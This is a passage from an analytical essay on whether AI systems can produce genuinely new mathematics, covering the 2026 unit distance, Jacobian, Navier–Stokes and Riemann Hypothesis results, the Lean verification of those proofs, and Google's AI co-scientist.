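The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive but differed on how much invention it required.

Sawin explained why people had missed the counterexample. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one other field and take more and more of its points, but every field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a different choice would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

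Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had brought these experts together to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to do that. Wood also criticized the model's paper for leaving out closely related earlier work.

Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert can always guess a hint, and there are 2^k possible hints of k bits, so he proposed a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That takes one bit, but should count for more because it was so unexpected. Another hint would be to generalize the known construction, and a third, which Sawin supplied, would be to try fields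 of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guessed that the list would be fairly short. He expected a much longer list for Guth and Katz's proof on the related distinct distances problem, because it used several surprising ideas from elsewhere.

Arul Shankar rated the model's contribution higher. He wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and can carry them out. He had read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample, although the literature favoured the conjecture. A system that only repeated the views in its training data would presumably have tried to prove the conjecture.

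The disproof gave a new answer, and it would be hard to deny that using a growing sequence of fields was also a new method in this part of geometry.

The disproof introduced no new concept, because number theorists already had a name for everything in it. One could argue that it ranks below a new method, since Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's own. Shankar's remarks support a higher classification, because he calls it a change of paradigm in which the model fixed the primes and varied the field, while Erdős had fixed the field and varied the primes. But he adds that the first half of that change is familiar in some areas of number theory, which fits a new method better than a new concept.

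Later evidence suggests that more than one model can reach the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration. But the system's developers already knew that a counterexample existed, and they describe its 22-page draft as "pursuing" a bound.

### Counterexamples and proofs

A second famous conjecture was disproved two months later. A polynomial map uses polynomials to compute a new point from a given one, such as (x, y, z). Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic according to Understanding AI, presented a counterexample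 in three dimensions and said that it came from work with Claude Fable 5.

This counterexample is much easier to check than the unit distance one. A computer can multiply out the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point. The answer was new, but judging the method would require knowing how Alpöge and Claude found it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that outsiders reading such announcements often do not know how many attempts failed or how much people guided the model.

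Both results refuted a conjecture by constructing a counterexample, and Gowers thought this mattered. He first misheard the unit distance news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but expected a proof to need a major new idea.

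If AI could only refute conjectures, the ceiling argument would still hold in a narrower form. Gowers doubted that this limit would last, and results from the following months support his doubt.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Famous successes do not show how often a model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, working for Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, therefore settled on a list of problems before running any model. From the 652 problems then open on his site, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. A person's solution to one of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

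A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help. It could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. Across all attempts it solved five:

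| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| #1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| #74, on colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| #126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| #571, on how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

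On 56 of the other conjectures, Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts. That is about three attempts each, so it may still be able to solve some of them. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the fixed-budget run.

Three of the five results are proofs, so Astra can do more than refute conjectures. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture says that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices.

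Astra's proof takes every possible ordering of a graph's vertices, counts the vertices joined by an edge to the first one in each ordering, and adds up these counts. If the graph has n vertices and m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra showed that if the graph does not contain some tree with k vertices, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than this contains every tree with k vertices. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

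The disproof of #74 also shows that calling a result a "refutation" is a poor guide to its difficulty. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours to give joined vertices different colours, even if two would be enough for any finite part after deleting very few edges. Astra showed that three colours are always enough for the whole graph if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part. This refutes the conjecture with a proof about every such graph rather than the construction of a single example.

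Gowers's idea of counting hints holds up better than the distinction between proofs and counterexamples. The proofs of #126 and #548 are short and may have needed few hints. Bloom considers #571 the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

Astra's proofs are the kind of result that Wyeth said in 2025 would count against his view, but they do not clearly meet his other standard, "conceptual knowledge production". People also chose all 68 questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's view that finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.

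### The release of October 6, 2026

In August, OpenAI had already published ten results by an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing for the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model, and each solution came with a Lean proof. On October 6 the company published far more results from another unreleased model, and reports differed on how many problems that model had solved.

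The repository contained 722 manuscripts in 372 "families". A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of problems. Reports that the work covers more than 300 long-standing problems are consistent with the number of families, though some families contain only partial solutions. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, which matches neither count, and does not explain the figure.

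OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Counting each family as one success gives a success rate of about 9%, but a family may not correspond to exactly one of those problems, and some results may be wrong.

| Test | Problems attempted | Reported successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, apparently new solutions | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, formal statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
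| Adamczewski and Bloom, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 families | about 9% |

These rates do not show a simple trend, because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. Only Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems for their difficulty and had every success checked in Lean.

Many of the October proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI does not appear to have given an exact number. A company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, and none of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi (2026),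 in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company also revised 14 of the remaining 719 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements and citations.

OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI did not release the prompts it used for individual problems, but thezvi quotes one line given to the model, "the intention is that you should resolve it". OpenAI gave the same encouragement for thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, so the line revealed nothing about any particular problem, unlike the hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

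The reported results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. If the proof holds up, it is a very important new answer. Experts will have to read the proofs to establish whether this or any of the other results contains a new concept, and most had barely started reading when the next announcement came.

### What outsiders can inspect of the October 26 claims

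On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results, and released each in a different way.

The first is a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves spread out. OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction. Mathematicians had previously proved that conjecture in up to three dimensions. The manuscript is public, so experts can check the argument.

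The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain problems have no algorithm much faster than exponential search. OpenAI says it verified the result in Lean, and The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that both the written proof and the Lean version will be public. Outsiders would then have to check that the Lean statement expresses the hypothesis, and that the written argument is the one Lean verified, which was a problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, lead the group that will explain the result.

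The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has given it only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until it is released, nobody else can check the proof or judge what is new in it, so the claim cannot count as evidence for or against the ceiling argument.

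## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

Yang–Mills is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

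Anyone can check the Lean versions of both proofs, so these cases are much firmer evidence than the Yang–Mills claim. But mathematicians are still working out what ideas the proofs contain, and the ceiling argument depends on what those ideas are as well as on whether the results are true.

### A fluid that breaks down under a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f a force from outside. Then

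∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure differences, friction and the outside force on the parcel. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalized sense, but he left open whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth. If it doesn't, the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. A blowup has to overcome friction, which tends to smooth out the motion.

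The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows four answers. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, some smooth outside force can make a fluid blow up in those same two settings. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest moving, and a vortex forms and spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster. The fluid's speed grows without bound, although its total energy stays finite.

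This leaves A and B open, because a fluid might break down under a carefully designed force and still behave well without one. Without its force, OpenAI's fluid would stay at rest. Scientific American reported that the Clay problem as written is solved, but that many experts think of it as having no outside force. The method depends so heavily on the force that it may not extend to the unforced version.

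Rearranging the equation shows why a force helps:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u.

A mathematician can choose almost any motion, even one that becomes infinitely fast, and calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite or rough, and the solution doesn't count. The hard part is finding a motion in which the terms on the right grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

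### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. They ran many copies of the model as agents, which could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

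The staff asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth and other groups to prove that they can blow up. In the unit distance problem, Gowers had counted whether to prove or disprove the conjecture as the first hint an expert would need. OpenAI did not need this hint because it had enough computing power to try both.

The staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. In August, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano had told Scientific American that the natural path to Navier–Stokes would go through Euler. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler fluid can blow up without any outside force.

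This surprised OpenAI's staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now their most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. In the process, agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes computing would cost $6 million to $10 million at the public prices of OpenAI's best available model.

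The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, so about 170 billion went to other problems, including Euler. The agents solved one of the six Millennium problems then open. Their failure on the other five is weak evidence about what the model could do, because staff took agents off those problems after a few days. OpenAI does not say how many groups worked on Navier–Stokes without success.

People therefore chose the problems, recognized that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved the computing power and arranged for groups to share insights. These decisions mattered because a Lean check cannot measure how promising an unfinished proof is. According to the company, they included no mathematical ideas from people, since the later prompts drew on what the agents had already found.

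This is difficult for outsiders to confirm. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its only author, though it acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. An anonymous researcher objects in the Belgian Mathematical Society's essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that readers cannot distinguish the agents' contributions from those of the company's researchers.

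### Where the method came from

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published their own proof of a blowup in the Euler equations. Their proof used a smooth outside force. They had worked with several AI models, including OpenAI's, but Buckmaster credited the underlying approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

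Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their approach. Most researchers looking for a blowup were using computer simulations and then proving that the errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed techniques that need no computer. He and Córdoba construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them in an "infinite cascade" that blows up. By 2023 they had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with an outside force. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the approach did not meet the Clay problem's requirements.

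A simpler example shows how smooth parts can add up to something rough. The waves sin(4^k x)/2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all smooth, and their heights shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 1. But the steepest slope of wave k is 2^k, which grows without limit, and the sum has no well-defined slope at any point.

The remaining step was to build a cascade whose combined force is smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams appear to have done this. The overall strategy was therefore already in published papers that a language model could have read, and the new part was a way around a known obstacle.

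Specialists disagree about how large a step that was. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, reports that Terence Tao thought Alpöge and Buckmaster's method did not seem far, in principle, from a blowup for Navier–Stokes too. Martin Hairer, a 2014 Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. But Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" and would find a complete proof a big surprise. They invented the approach, so their surprise is some evidence that the last step was hard.

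Alpöge and Buckmaster may have influenced OpenAI's proof as well. Buckmaster told NPR that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI knew more about their approach than it had disclosed. He and Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

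The Belgian Mathematical Society essay distinguishes between using confidential drafts, learning from a rumour that a strategy was promising, and finding a similar method independently. Public information doesn't settle which of these happened. The difference matters for the failure premise. If the drafts were in the training data, the decisive step may have been there too, in which case the agents would not have gone beyond their training to find it. If only a rumour reached OpenAI, the agents still had to find the step, although the company had a good reason to spend millions of dollars looking for it.

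OpenAI's Euler result is less open to this doubt. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the version with an outside force, and OpenAI's agents solved the version without one. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents had used a totally different method for Euler but a similar one for Navier–Stokes. If he is right, the Euler result is better evidence than the Navier–Stokes result that AI can go beyond what it has learned.

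In the dispute over credit, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI recognizes that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

On November 20 the pair announced a solution to Navier–Stokes that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Removing the outside force would be the most valuable improvement, but the result could be stronger in other ways, so it is too early to treat the unforced problem as solved. If the new proof depends on a numerical calculation, as some earlier blowup proofs did, outsiders will also need the files that prove the numerical errors are small enough.

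### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI released a 166-page paper along with the Lean proof and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments.

To illustrate the problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. This shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

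In the Navier–Stokes proof, the paper and the Lean code differ in an estimate that controls a function by its rate of change in a certain direction. To control the function's first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of that rate of change, while the Lean code uses m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. The Lean estimate is weaker, but the functions can be differentiated any number of times, and Lean verified that the final theorem still follows. Lean did not verify the paper's sharper estimate. The two versions also have different bounds on the effect of pressure, with different proofs.

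Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen said he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The study also proves that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can make that prediction correctly in every case. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent mathematicians from checking a particular paper against its Lean version.

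OpenAI left the work of such checking to others. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting but "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Maynard was among 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement criticizing the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

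Their complaint is also a reason to be cautious about the ceiling argument. The Navier–Stokes result is clearly a new answer, but to judge whether the agents also found a substantial new method, specialists have to separate the paper's important steps from hundreds of routine estimates and compare those steps with what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis says

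The zeta function is a sum with one term for every whole number:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

It also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for every prime number p, so its behaviour depends on where the primes are. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and studied where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

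If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than (√x · ln x)/(8π), for any x above about 2,700. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. The actual error there is 38,262, out of about 37.6 billion primes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mathematicians can confirm a case like this by counting, but they need a proof to guarantee the limit for numbers too large to check.

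In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics. He was "pretty sure" that someone would have to create a new type of mathematics or connect two areas that nobody had connected before. A new type of mathematics would be a new concept, but a connection between two areas could be a new method built from known concepts. So even if Tao was right, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis need not contain the kind of novelty that is hardest for AI according to the ceiling argument.

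### Alpöge's route to the proof

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student. In a four-page note, he gives a timeline compiled by Claude. It starts on October 6 with a "Stepanov determinant" and ends 41 days later, on November 16, with "GRH". This is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis to related functions that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

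The first entry refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The proof needs an upper limit on N, the number of points on such a curve. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a zero of multiplicity m at every point, just as (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so mN ≤ D and N ≤ D/m. For example, if D = 1,050 and m = 10, the curve has at most 105 points.

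The method establishes the multiplicity using derivatives, which have no equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts a highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. Number theorists have used such lifts for decades. When the sum over primes has length X, the chain contains about √X lifts, or about a million if X is a trillion. Like the unit distance disproof, the construction depends on letting a quantity grow without limit, in this case the number of lifts.

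Reports of the note differ on which part of this idea came from Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity by a growing chain of lifts. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain himself and that Claude worked out how long it had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length. If Claude proposed the chain, it contributed the central method; otherwise, it completed a person's method by supplying the length, which may have been the hardest part to find.

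Alpöge expects the step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has not mastered large parts of the mathematics. He based his description of Claude's work on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

Outsiders can't check his account of who did what, because he has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports. The number of failed attempts is also unknown. The announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare the proof with that model's training data.

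Alpöge published the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. His employer's interest is a reason to want more evidence about how much of the work Claude did, though it doesn't affect whether the Lean proof is valid.

Even on Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof was a collaboration in which a number theorist with years of preparation chose the setting and steered the model. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked on Navier–Stokes with much less mathematical guidance, so that proof is better evidence about autonomy. But they extended a strategy that specialists had already published, so the Riemann proof may be better evidence about novelty.

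### What the Lean check established

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. According to Maier, volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no explanatory comments. Alpöge had also produced a prose draft with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he judged it unreadable.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, examined the code within about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on November 21, they stated their "full confidence" in the proof. They had checked four things:

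1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. The code runs. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's final theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
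4. Every step is valid. Several programs checked the raw proof, including Lean's kernel, the small core program that applies its logical rules, and checkers written independently in other programming languages.

Two of those checkers have a mathematical guarantee, based on set theory, that no invalid proof can pass. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof steps, in case the original code contained something malicious.

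According to Maier, a few long runs were still unfinished on the morning of November 22, including part of the official kernel's check of the full proof file. But Lean's own checker had already accepted every part of the code separately, and no check had rejected the proof.

The main remaining risk would be that the formal statement means something other than the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers read the definitions to rule this out. They also combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. An error in the definition of the zeta function would probably have made this derivation fail.

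The certification covers the generalized version only for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in evenly spaced sequences, though mathematicians often use the same name for a version that includes broader families. A Lean check also can't establish who had an idea, whether it was new, or why the proof works. If Alpöge later publishes a readable proof, mathematicians will have to check that too, because its argument may differ from the one checked in Lean.

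### Masullo's unfinished draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Masullo started in the first year of his Stanford doctorate and had planned to spend another year on the text. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months. Conrad said they released it early because silence would have encouraged the belief that human creativity requires AI.

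Masullo aims to prove more than Alpöge did, since his draft covers Hecke L-functions, a family that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. The draft gives a formula relating the positions of the zeros to arithmetic data, and the introduction outlines how to get from that formula to the conclusion. But page 522 has only a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and did not say whether the strategy was sound. On November 29, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) still described the draft as incomplete, with gaps in its logic.

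The draft does not yet show that a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI. If Masullo completes it, mathematicians can compare the two proofs and see whether Claude's uses ideas that a person working alone did not need.

### How new the Riemann proof is

The named ingredients of Alpöge's proof are known. Besides Stepanov's method and theta lifts, Maier mentions Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas, both established parts of number theory. On this evidence, the proof's main novelty is that it connects Stepanov's method with theta lifts, which is the second of the two possibilities Tao had described. That connection would be a new method, and probably a much more important one than the combination of optimization techniques that AlphaEvolve used for matrices.

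The proof could still contain a new concept. A long Lean proof needs intermediate definitions, and one of them might be an idea that other mathematicians want to use. It could have an unhelpful name and no explanation of its purpose, somewhere in 17 million lines without comments. Every concept in a Lean proof can ultimately be expressed in Lean's existing language, but this is equally true of concepts that people have introduced, so it doesn't count against the proof's originality.

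The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", but they did not assess how new those ideas are when they certified it. According to International Business Times, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told reporters that a correct proof, once understood, could complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the 250,000 pages than by the claim itself. Understanding AI says it is not yet possible to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will help in other areas.

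A shorter proof would make this easier to judge. On November 29, Datta reported that a team of mathematicians had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If so, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary. The shorter version is still a lot to read, but specialists could realistically study its main steps and compare them with earlier work. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans to write a proper account of it.

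### The forecasts these results overtook

Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Expert opinion had shifted by 2026, but a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis still seemed far off. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. According to Hindustan Times, Tao suggested in October that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050. He had already seen the Navier–Stokes result and had done research with AlphaEvolve.

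The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. They gave it a 10% probability, Understanding AI reports. One such miss is weak evidence against their judgment, since events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. The Clay Institute will take longer to decide, because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers awarding a prize.

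These forecasts were about when AI would help to solve the problem, so their failure does not refute the claim that some kinds of research are permanently beyond AI. But it makes expert judgements about which problems are too difficult weaker evidence for that claim. People could also make the opposite error by now expecting the same progress in every field. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve such a problem doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

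## Hypotheses in biology and other laboratory sciences

A biologist testing a new hypothesis usually has to grow something, wait and measure, whereas Lean can check a proof in hours and a program can check a matrix scheme in moments. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where checking is relatively fast, and checking in the life sciences is more complex and expensive.

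### When the checker is an experiment

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. Its experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and, because measurements are noisy, for 5% of false ones. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the laboratory can expect about 1.6 correct positives and 0.9 false ones, so roughly 64% of its positive results are correct. If only one in 1,000 is true, the 20 have a 2% chance of including a true one, and the laboratory can still expect about one false positive.

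A hit rate of one in 1,000 is good enough for a search with a reliable automatic checker, but it is nearly useless in a laboratory. A system that proposes experiments has to rank its best ideas near the top before anyone has tested them, so the failure premise is a bigger problem here than in mathematics.

Experimental results are also harder to interpret than the result of a Lean check. In the example, one in five true hypotheses fails its test, so when a hypothesis fails, a biologist may not know whether it was wrong or the cells were in poor condition. A positive result confirms a prediction, but several explanations may lead to the same prediction.

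### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0. Some agents write hypotheses and others criticize or combine them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in simulated debates and turns the results into ratings like those used in chess, so the system can prioritize hypotheses without any experiment.

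José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had already answered in unpublished work. The question was about phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages have a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread by making heads of their own and fitting them with phage tails. Penadés's group had found the same cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria. This was puzzling because a given tail can usually attach to only a narrow range of hosts. Their experiments showed that the heads can leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages that infect other species.

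The researchers gave the co-scientist a short background summary and asked how cf-PICIs spread between species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICI heads interact with tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

Much of the answer was already in print, however. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper whose title said that these elements steal phage tails "to spread in nature", and the co-scientist had this paper. At the time, the group thought the tails came from phages in the same cell. Penadés later told New Scientist that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, which the system put together. The idea that the elements take tails from many kinds of phage was new to the public literature, but Penadés already knew it.

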